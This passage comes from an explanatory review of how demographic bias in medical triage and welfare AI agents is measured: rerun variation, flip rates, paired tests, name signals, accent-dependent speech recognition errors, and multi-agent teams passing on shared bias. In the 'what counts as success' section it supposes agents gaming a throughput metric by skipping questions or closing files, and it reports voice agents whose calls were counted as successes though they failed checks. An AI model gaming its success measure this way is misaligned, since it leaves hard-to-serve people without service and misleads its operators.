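| Give an opioid | 2.5% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Assign ESI level 1 or 2 | 7.6% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Admit | 14.2% | 22.1% | 3.5% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| All six | 8.7% | 21.5% | 2.5% |

Tossing a coin would give a floor of 50%, so Llama's choice of urgency level was not far from random on these cases. Model size did not predict the floor, as the two smallest models, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, had the lowest and highest overall floors, at 2.5% and 23.7%. A hospital therefore can't rely on a floor measured on another model. A low floor doesn't show that an agent is good, since an agent that discharged every patient would have a floor of zero.

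Some of the variation may come from the prompt, which gave no criteria for advising caution with controlled drugs, so the model may have interpreted the task differently on different runs. Without the decision about whether to advise caution, Haiku's floor falls to 6.8%.

Haiku made the same choice all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and its choices varied only in the other 21. A name is also most likely to change the decision in close calls like these, so Morla and colleagues wrote 20 of their 48 test cases as close calls.

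Bellibatlu and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the floor, one of which was to take the majority decision of five runs. This cut Haiku's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. Voting helps most when the agent strongly favors one decision. If it admits a patient 90% of the time, voting lowers the floor from 18% to 1.7%, but if it admits the patient half the time, a vote of five is as unpredictable as a single run.

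The other method was to set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely word. This lowered the floor to zero for three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. A model on a commercial server, gpt-oss-20b, still gave different answers to the same prompt in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature 0. Such servers process several users' requests together, which can change the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change an answer.

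A test at temperature 0 may also be a poor guide to how an agent behaves at a higher temperature. At temperature 0, a new name that lowers the chance of admission from 51% to 49% could change the decision every time, while one that lowers it from 95% to 60%, a much larger effect, might not change it at all.

### Why a flip rate can hide a real effect

Suppose an agent admits a patient with probability p₀ in one version of a case and p₁ in the other. The two decisions differ if the agent admits only the first patient or only the second:

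expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

By the same reasoning, two runs of one version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is that version's floor. The average of the two floors is p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁). Subtracting this from the expected flip rate leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², or (p₁ − p₀)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (p₁ − p₀)²

| Chance of admission, first and second version | Floor, first version | Floor, second version | Expected flip rate |
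|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% and 60% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% and 70% | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| 10% and 20% | 18% | 32% | 26% |

In the second row, the change of name raises the chance of admission by 10 percentage points, but the expected flip rate equals the first version's floor. A tester who measured only that floor would see no effect. In the third row, an equally large effect produces a flip rate below the first version's floor. A 10-point effect raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average of both floors, because the formula squares the effect. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

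Without measuring how often decisions change when the same case is repeated, researchers can just as easily mistake random variation for bias. In a small pilot of FairMedAgent, with four cases and one run of each version, changing the patient from a privately insured white man to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original version unchanged altered 5 of 24. The comparison was also flawed because the researchers had reworded one of the original version's prompts after the model refused it. They make no claim about bias from the pilot.

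### Counting the direction of the changes

A signed paired test finds effects that a flip rate hides, by counting the changes in each direction separately. Take 1,000 cases in which the new name raises the chance of admission from 50% to 60%. On average, the results are:

| | Second version admitted | Second version discharged |
|---|---|---|
| First version admitted | 300 | 200 |
| First version discharged | 300 | 200 |

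The decision changes in 500 cases, as many as random variation alone would produce. But if the name had no effect, about 250 changes would go each way. Instead, 300 go towards admission and 200 away from it, a split that would arise by chance about once in 100,000 tests. Comparing the two counts in this way is known as McNemar's test. The difference between the counts, divided by the number of cases, is p₁ − p₀, so the test measures the effect rather than its square. It needs only one run of each version.

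The test needs many cases. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it detected a 10-point shift 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and almost never with 16. FairMedAgent's 16 cases can give a rough estimate of the floor, but a search for bias would need far more.

The test also fails if the effect helps some patients and harms others. When the simulated shift was 10 points up in half the cases and 10 points down in the rest, the test detected it only 5% of the time with 300 cases, no better than chance. This can happen in practice. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini tilted in opposite directions for younger and older women. A tester who suspects such a pattern can analyse the age groups separately. If nobody knows which cases shift in which direction, the only solution is to run both versions of every case many times.

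Editing a patient's description may also change a model's answer just because the wording is different. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers to medical exam questions, while rephrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The variation between reruns can therefore be too low a threshold for identifying bias.

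Paraphrasing can overstate random variation, because even small changes of wording in a medical case may alter its meaning. As a further check, FairMedAgent's pilot added medically irrelevant details, such as the patient's eye colour or an invented nationality. The direction of the changes in decisions also helps to separate bias from random variation, because varied rewordings should push decisions both ways. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, the model's answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after paraphrasing, but the changes consistently made it less likely to choose "professor" for women.

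In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews tested 24 set-ups of 17 models. Changing the patient's race or sex altered answers more often than rerunning the same case unchanged did, but the median difference was only half a percentage point. None of their 1,386 comparisons of average ratings and opioid decisions remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point out of ten. For offers of opioids, the least precise comparison could not rule out a difference of 16 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence against bias in pain ratings, but much weaker evidence about opioid offers.

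### What names and labels signal

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the names used in their study, to check what the names signal besides ethnicity. The volunteers always recognised the intended race, but they also rated Black-coded names as lower in social status 56% of the time, and never did so for white-coded names. They assumed that 95% of Hispanic-coded names belonged to people born abroad. Ten volunteers are a small sample, but *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* reports the same link between names and class in five surveys totalling more than 11,000 people.

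Choosing different names solves only part of the problem. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Names that signal race clearly therefore tend to signal a lower class too. A patient called Tanisha may be treated worse because of either signal, but a test that uses her name may not show how a Black patient called Nia would be treated.

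A single name can also affect ratings apart from the group it represents. In the pain study, Gemma 3 rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher on average than that of Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, though both names stood for white men. If Baker had been the only white man, the effect of that one name would have looked like a difference between groups, so Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group.

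If swapping names in a test doesn't change a model's answers, the model may not have recognised the group the names were meant to signal. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess users' race from requests for advice on health, pay and law. GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and about 10% of the time from dialect.

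An explicit label avoids that problem, but it may not resemble the records an agent will read. FairMedAgent states the patient's group in a single line, whereas Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that real records often convey it through names, postcodes and the way staff write. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least two ways of signalling race gave clearly opposite results. One model, OLMo 2, answered differently when users wrote in African American English, even though it never identified them as Black. Swapping a patient's name or label would not reveal this kind of bias.

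### Written cases and real patients

Models can often identify a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed five models four identical applications under different names. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of fairness towards any group.

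The researchers then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Model responses identified it as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and the study still found no reliable demographic difference in hiring, lending or triage. This is more reassuring than the equal rankings, though for triage the study could have missed a shift of up to 0.23 places in a list of four. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. A tester who always put the same group first could mistake this order effect for bias.

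Morla and colleagues had a practitioner review their triage cases without telling the reviewer that the study was about fairness. The reviewer rated the cases 4.25 out of 5 for realism but agreed with only two-thirds of the intended answers. The reviewer mainly objected that the test required a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate each case, while real triage puts patients in order of priority.

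FairMedAgent leaves out other parts of a real system. Its agent follows a fixed sequence of steps and cannot look up guidelines, and no separate software checks its orders. The written case also supplies the symptoms, so the test cannot detect an agent that misunderstands one patient or asks another fewer questions. Such tests show whether an agent reacts to a detail under these conditions, but not how many patients would be harmed.

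### A procedure for reporting results

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose four steps for studies that report flip rates:

1. Run each version of every case several times, mixing the versions in random order and recording when each run took place. Change nothing between runs of the same version.
2. Report the floor for each decision separately, because an average can hide large differences.
3. Report each demographic flip rate beside the floors of both versions, and use a signed paired test to look for a consistent direction. Draw conclusions about individual cases only from repeated runs of both versions.
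4. State the model's settings, and test it at the settings used with real patients.

The third step applies to two versions at a time. Morla and colleagues show that studies comparing the spread across several groups need a floor adjusted for the number of groups.

Measuring the random variation in one version took 800 calls to the model, and each further version run ten times takes another 800. Decisions that rarely vary need more cases. To expect 25 changed decisions from random variation alone, a tester would need about 140 cases for caution with controlled drugs but 1,125 for intensive care. Companies can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so a hospital would have to repeat the measurements whenever that may have happened. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the hospitals least able to afford this are often those that treat the most patients on Medicaid or with limited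 English.

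## How can an agent's planning create unequal outcomes?

Most counterfactual swaps give a model a finished case, with the symptoms or the income already written down. A working agent has to put the case together itself. When it plans, it chooses the steps that lead from a request to a decision. It decides what counts as success, what to ask or look up, how to interpret what a person says or writes, what to remember, and when to stop or hand over to a human. Any of these choices can leave some people worse off than others with equal needs, even if the agent applies the same rule to everyone at the end.

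Researchers have measured clear differences between groups in how well software understands speech. For the other choices, they have mostly found errors that could affect some groups more than others, without checking whether this happens.

### What counts as success

An agent works towards the goal its operator sets, and if that goal is easy to measure, the agent may neglect people who are hard to serve. Suppose a hospital scores its triage agent on the share of calls it finishes within four minutes. Calls with patients who need an interpreter take longer, so the agent can improve its score by skipping a question. A benefits agent scored on closed cases can improve its score by asking for a letter and closing the file when none arrives. The care-programme software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar fault, because it accurately predicted health care costs when hospitals wanted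 to find illness.

Asking people whether they got what they wanted is not a safe alternative. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer calls. The caller declared its goal met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of them (54%) failed a check of what the agent had done. A benefits claimant who can log in to an account would soon notice such a failure, while someone without internet access might learn of it only when a payment didn't arrive. This difference is plausible, but the test did not compare groups.

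When an agent divides something scarce, such as hours of home help, success also depends on a rule for dividing it fairly. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules models use when nobody gives them one. The researchers told seven models to imagine being one of four pirates who share ten items. They told each model what the items were worth to it and which ones it would get, then asked whether its share was acceptable or whether it would swap with another pirate. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who answered the same questions.

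Proportional and envy-free divisions are easy to confuse. When four pirates divide a treasure, the division is proportional if each gets at least a quarter of the total value, by their own estimate. It is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share. Suppose one pirate values the whole treasure at $200, their own share at $55, and another pirate's share at $70. Their share meets the proportional standard because it is worth more than $50 to them, but the division isn't envy-free because they would prefer the $70 share.

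Models and people both rated envy-free divisions as fair most often, but the models were stricter about other divisions. People accepted a share that met only a weaker guarantee than these two about half the time. Most models did so far less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. The question also affected which rule a model used. In their written reasoning, three models mostly checked whether their share was a quarter of the total when it was the only share they saw. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. The wording of an agency's instructions could therefore determine which fairness rule is applied, without anyone having chosen it.

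This is indirect evidence about triage and welfare because the models evaluated their own shares, and none of the rules included need as a factor, though triage and welfare decisions are supposed to depend on it.

### What to ask or look up

A triage agent that opens a patient's record may find a lot of information about someone with a regular doctor and almost none about someone who has just moved to the country. If it asks both the same three questions, it will still have less information about the second. A benefits agent that relies on a state wage database will have to ask for documents from people with irregular pay, like the father in the first section. Treating everyone the same when gathering information leaves the agent with less information about some people, or gives some people more work.

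Agents that interview patients also miss much of the relevant information. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) scored models on how much of it they collected, and the best model scored 0.385 out of 1. DeepSeek-V3 asked fewer questions than other models, which led to wrong diagnoses. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that models often missed past illnesses and allergies and often failed to follow up on unclear answers. Patients speaking a second language probably give more unclear answers and are therefore more affected by these failures, but neither study reported results by group.

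In one part of their experiment, Morla and colleagues let the model request one more piece of information before deciding about a person, and compared how often it did so across groups. In hiring, Anthropic's Haiku made this request for 16.7% of profiles with a Black woman's name, 13.3% with a Black man's name, 10.0% with a white man's name and 8.3% in each of the other three groups. Each group had 60 decisions, so the highest and lowest rates represent ten requests and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in triage was only 2.8 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant in any field.

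The test recorded only the model's requests for information. The model never received an answer and nobody had to spend time finding one, so the test does not show how often a real agent would send people from each group to look for a letter. An agent that doesn't ask for missing information may also guess it, which is a particular risk when it fills in an application on someone's behalf.

### How to interpret speech

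Voice agents depend on speech recognition, and researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, and concludes that it came mainly from how the systems processed sound.

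*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. The researchers, who work for a speech technology company, recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. The table shows word error rates for seven of the accents, averaged over 12 openly available models and for the most accurate of the 12.

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Most accurate model |
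|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General US | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern US | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

The best model makes fewer mistakes with every accent, but the error ratios between accents barely change. African American speakers have about 1.4 times the error rate of General US speakers in both columns, and Singaporean speakers have more than twice that rate.

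*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings to see whether they had improved over time. It compared a standard accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets. Some new systems were much worse than their predecessors with minority accents, in one case by 65 points. Developers may not notice such setbacks, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations they published for these systems covered a range of accents.

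Speech recognition results are far worse for some dialects. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an error rate of 89% for OpenAI's Whisper on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 30% after further training on recordings of Patois. Much of this gap therefore seems to come from the developers' choice of training data.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that studies of this kind use inconsistent methods and can reach wrong conclusions if they ignore other differences between speakers. In the call-centre recordings, for example, each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, and nine of the ten African American speakers are women. Small, unbalanced samples can't explain the general finding that some accents fare worse, because it has appeared in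 so many datasets, but the exact ranking of accents is less certain.

### From a wrong word to a failed task

A single transcription error can ruin a case, though many do no harm. If a patient says the pain began "las' night" and the software writes "at night", the triage agent loses the information that the pain has lasted for hours. A benefits applicant might say "my sister staying with us", leaving out "is" as African American English allows. If the software writes "stayed", the agent counts one fewer person in the household, which may reduce the food benefit. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) cites a real example from medical conversations that mix two languages, where speech recognition looked acceptable overall but got many of the important words wrong.

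Two experiments used synthetic voices and simulated customers to measure how many tasks agents completed. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on calls about airlines, computer support and personnel matters in health care. When the caller had a French accent, agents that first turn speech into text completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the worst-affected agent completed 17 points fewer. Three agents that process the sound directly showed no significant loss of accuracy. Among the agents that transcribe first, those that got names, dates and codes right also completed the most tasks. One wrong character makes a confirmation code useless, though it hardly affects the transcript's word error rate.

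Agents that process sound directly can still have this problem. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on shopping calls, and a mix of accents reduced completed tasks by 1 point for Google's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. The other experiment also tested the OpenAI model and found no significant harm from a French accent. The results may differ because of the choice of accents or the shopping tasks' reliance on names and email addresses, and chance may have contributed too. A hospital or welfare office would need to test its own agent with the accents of the people it serves.

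### How to interpret writing

An agent can also misunderstand a story that it receives word for word. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient preoccupied with money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve fairly small open models then answered the exam questions. They were wrong 36.5% of the time with the clinician's version and 46.2% with the patients' versions.

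In one case, the clinician's version read "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia. When the patient's version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", 8 of the 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They apparently took the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient was denying it.

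Besides differing in style, the patients' versions were over twice as long and often contained extra details, such as a home remedy. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for length and added content, and it halved when the same model first rewrote the patient's account in clinical language. This supports the idea that the models have trouble reading such accounts. But a model wrote the patients' words, and Singh and colleagues do not present them as representative of real communities, so the experiment measures an effect of style, not a difference between groups of people.

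### What to remember

A triage agent might keep a note that a patient was "anxious" at the last visit and attribute today's breathlessness to anxiety. A benefits agent might record that a claimant missed a deadline, but not that the agency sent the letter to an old address.

Remembered details can change decisions. Jarrett and colleagues found that describing the sicker of two patients as a frequent visitor could lead a model to prioritize the other one. The effect of past conversations seems to be smaller. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) gave models the history of a user's earlier chats before asking a high-stakes question. The differences in answers between demographic groups were often statistically significant but small, and the topics of the earlier chats explained more than any guess about who the user was. Topics could still disadvantage a group whose members more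 often need to ask about debt or eviction, for example. The study attached the histories to unrelated questions, so an agent that builds up its own memory of a person may behave differently.

Agents also forget things within a single call. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, they succeeded on 56.3% of calls with two requests, 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. Some calls failed because the agent lost track of an action the caller had already confirmed when the next request came up. A claimant who has lost a job, moved house and had a baby has three changes to report at once. People in unstable circumstances would therefore get worse service from such an agent even if it understood every word, though no one has tested this on benefits calls.

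### When to stop or hand over to a human

A triage agent may stop asking questions once its confidence in an answer is high enough, which happens sooner for a patient with textbook symptoms. A benefits agent may end the call after two failed identity checks and tell the caller to visit an office. A retired person who lives nearby can make that trip in an hour, but a shift worker loses a day's pay.

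An agent's decision to transfer a caller to a human can depend on factors unrelated to the task. The agents in *VAmoS Part Deux* transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones, although no task required a transfer and the callers did not ask for one. Such a difference would disadvantage calm patients and claimants if human staff are better at solving problems, or angry ones if a transfer means joining a long queue. The finding concerns tone, and it would amount to group bias only if agents mistook some dialects or accents for anger, or if groups differed in how they express frustration.

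An agent that limits failed attempts can end up refusing callers whose speech it recognizes poorly. Ray and colleagues found that agents often failed to take down names and email addresses correctly even when callers spelled them out, and some stopped responding after several failures. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent gets one caller's name right 90% of the time and another's 75% of the time. If it allows a single attempt, it will turn away 10% of callers like the first and 25% of callers like the second. Allowing a second attempt cuts these rates to 1% and about 6% if the attempts are independent, but they may not be, because the same name in the same accent is likely to cause the same mistake again.

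### How small gaps add up

Suppose a task consists of five independent steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds 98% of the time for one group and 95% for another, the agent completes the whole task for 90% of the first group and 77% of the second. These figures are an illustration and do not come from a real system. The general rule is:

chance of completing the task = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

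| Steps | 98% success per step | 95% success per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 22 |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 31 |

An auditor who checked each step separately would find gaps of only 3 points and might accept all of them.

This result assumes that failures are independent and that nobody corrects mistakes. If the same 5% of people fail at every step, perhaps because the agent cannot understand them at all, the overall success rate stays at 95% regardless of the number of steps. If the agent reads its notes back to the person and catches half of its errors, the success rates after five steps are 95% and 88%, and the gap falls from 13 percentage points to 7.

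Ray and colleagues added accents, background noise and interruptions to shopping calls, first separately and then all together, which allows a rough check of whether losses multiply. The second-to-last row of the table is a calculation that assumes each problem removes the same share of successes when combined with the others as it did alone.

| Tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
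| Clear American speech | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With interruptions | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All three, if losses multiply | about 30% | about 45% | about 31% |
| All three, as measured | 30% | 45% | 39% |

The calculation fits two of the agents closely but is too pessimistic for the third. Although these are conditions of a call rather than steps in a plan, they show how several moderate losses add up to a large one. A caller with an unfamiliar accent who phones from a noisy workplace faces more than one of these conditions.

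There is less evidence that problems make each other worse. Mojarad and Tang tested two features of African American English, the shortened word endings in "las'" and the missing "is" in "she happy". When both occurred in the same sentence, their effects on recognition errors added up but did not clearly reinforce each other. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the agents' success rate fell from 56.3% with two requests to 23.8% with four. If each request had succeeded or failed independently, the rate with two requests would mean a 75% chance of success for each, and the rate with four would have been 32%. Calls with more requests may also have been harder in other ways.

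### Does bias grow as a model does more?

Morla and colleagues predicted that bias would grow in more agent-like set-ups, but they did not find this (see the first section). Their test, AgentFairBench, uses invented profiles in three fields. In hiring, the model decides whether to advance a candidate and scores them out of 100. In lending, it decides on a loan and picks one of five interest rate bands. In triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates its urgency from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most urgent, the reverse of the ESI. Each profile comes in six versions, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

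The researchers test each version under four conditions meant to be increasingly agent-like. The model decides directly, reasons step by step first, imagines a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, or has the option of requesting more information. A fifth condition checks whether a longer prompt alone makes a difference, using an instruction that is as long as the reasoning one but doesn't ask for reasoning. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

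An early draft of the paper reported substantial disparity based on an uneven comparison. For each profile, it compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores with the gap between two runs of an unchanged profile. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are, even when all of them vary at random. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1.

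For normally distributed scores, the expected ratio without any bias is 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from the comparison itself. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model outputs yes at random 10% of the time, two runs differ in 18% of cases, but six runs include both answers in 47%.

The correct comparison is with the spread of six runs that differ only by chance, so a ratio of 1 means no more spread than chance would produce. The final analysis covers 34 combinations of model, field and condition. In 23 of them, the model's answers varied enough between runs to give a reliable ratio, and the median of those ratios was 0.88. Two ratios, both for Llama, were clearly above 1, but no group was consistently ahead or behind in either case.

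The researchers also ran a second test, which can detect a small but consistent difference. It shuffles the group labels within each profile thousands of times to measure how often chance alone would separate the groups' average scores as much as in the real data. The test found differences in four combinations, all in hiring. In each, profiles with white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 compared with the highest group. In one, Sonnet advanced 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women. The test found no differences in lending or triage. The triage part was large enough to detect a big effect about nine times in ten, but it would have missed a moderate one about half the time.

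Disparities did not grow steadily from one condition to the next in any field. The only marked rise was for Llama in lending, where the ratio went from 0.88 with the imagined debate to 2.40 with the option to request information. Prompt length made no clear difference either. These results count against the idea that asking a model to deliberate makes it more biased, at least for these four models.

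These results are much less informative about agents at work because, as noted in the first section, every condition was a single call to a model. The model also received each profile as finished text, so it could not misrecognize a spoken name at the first step and fail the remaining steps as a result.

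## Does a team of agents cancel bias or pass it on?

Developers of medical AI often divide one decision among several agents. Five agents might each give an opinion for a sixth to combine, or one agent might decide and another check the result. The developers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes, as colleagues do in a good hospital department.

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, gave an early reason to hope that a team of agents can cancel bias. They had GPT-4 play a small medical team reviewing 16 cases that doctors had misdiagnosed. The team included a colleague who argued against the first opinion and a senior doctor who looked for errors of reasoning. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After the discussion, the right diagnosis was among the team's top two in 61 runs (76%).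 Improvement was easy in this test because the first agent was told to make quick assumptions and the team could name two diagnoses at the end. The cases also contained mistakes that a second reader could find in the file. A bias that every agent shares is harder to find because no agent disagrees with it.

### Which errors average out

An agent's urgency rating can be split into three parts:

rating = right level + error all agents share + agent's own error

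When a team averages its ratings, errors that differ between agents partly cancel, more so in larger teams, but an error that every agent shares stays the same size. If every agent rates white patients 0.05 levels less urgent than otherwise identical Black patients, the average has the same 0.05-level gap whether the team has five agents or 500.

Right-or-wrong answers have a similar limit. Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

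variance = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If N independent agents each give a particular answer with probability p, the variance of the share giving that answer is p(1 − p) / N. If the answers of every two agents have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, so N agents are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones in reducing variance. When ρ is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, fifteen are equivalent to 1.9, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

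Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more alike.

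Voting can enlarge a shared bias in borderline cases and reduce it in clearer ones. Suppose that in a borderline case, each agent chooses the more urgent of two levels 55% of the time for a Black patient and 45% of the time for a white one. If five such agents vote independently, the majority chooses that level 59.3% and 40.7% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 18.6. In a clearer case, where each agent's chances are 10% and 5%, the majority chooses the more urgent level less than 1% of the time for either patient, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to less than 1.

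Agents that discuss a case seldom go back to the evidence, though doing so could make discussion better than a vote. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases handled by six designs of medical team. In 98% of the cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 29%, the final answer relied on an agent's role as an authority, and in 5% a wrong consensus overruled a minority that was right.

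Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a team is correct, and a few lines of instructions can produce it. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a surgical department discussing 20 patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. The agent chairing the discussion decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. This rose to 93% with instructions to be autocratic and fell to 2% with instructions to avoid risk and responsibility. Both sets of instructions made repeated runs agree more often, but only because the chair now gave the same answer for nearly every patient.

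### Twenty teams with the same bias

None of these studies compared demographic groups. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) made that comparison in *Disparity Laundering*, using 120 real emergency visits from a research database. They wrote a short description of each visit, then inserted one word to label the patient Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, as in "a 47-year-old Black male". They also kept a version without a label.

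Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The five agents first answered separately, giving an ESI level and five other decisions, such as whether to order tests or admit the patient. They then revised their answers over two rounds after reading their colleagues' decisions, and a final call to the model, in the role of the senior physician, made the team's decision. The researchers compared four communication patterns:

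- In a shared pool, every agent reads the other four.
- In a ring, every agent reads its two neighbours.
- In a chain, every agent reads only the one before it.
- In a hub, one agent reads the other four, and they read only that one.

With five models, this made 20 combinations, and in all 20 the team gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average than the white versions. The researchers ran each combination three times. The gap was in the same direction in 57 of the 60 runs and exactly zero in the other three. Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent triage than white ones in nearly every combination.

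The table shows the gap in ESI levels between Black and white versions, averaged over the four patterns. The first column uses the median of the five agents' separate answers. The last column gives the team's error, measured as its average distance from the level the hospital recorded, for the 60 cases with a reference level.

| Model | Gap before discussion | Gap in team decision | Ordinary error |
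|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.92–0.97 |
| MedGemma | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Llama | 0.053 | 0.049 | 1.00–1.01 |

The gap averaged 0.044 levels across all 20 combinations both before and after the discussion, so the teams passed the bias on almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues' data do not establish their further claim that every model has at least one communication pattern that amplifies its bias. The agents give their first answers before they communicate, so the pattern cannot affect those answers. Yet Mistral's gap in first answers ranged from 0.022 with the ring to 0.086 with the chain. That difference must be random variation, and it is larger than any of the changes between first answers and team decisions. The study shows that the gap persists after discussion, but it does not show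 which pattern is safest.

The gap is also small. If every changed decision moves by one level, a gap of 0.044 means that about four more patients in 100 get a more urgent level when the description calls them Black. The team's ordinary error is more than ten times as large in every combination, so it is the greater danger to any single patient. The gap still matters because it consistently favours one group and therefore adds up over thousands of patients, whereas random errors would not.

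The models underrated patients' urgency more often than they overrated it, so the extra urgency given to Black patients brought their ratings slightly closer to the recorded level with four of the five models. Some readers may therefore see this bias as harmless or even helpful. Wang and colleagues reply that it uses up scarce emergency capacity and makes care depend on who patients are instead of what they need. A white patient with the same symptoms may also wait longer, although raising that patient's urgency rating would be a better correction than lowering the Black patient's.

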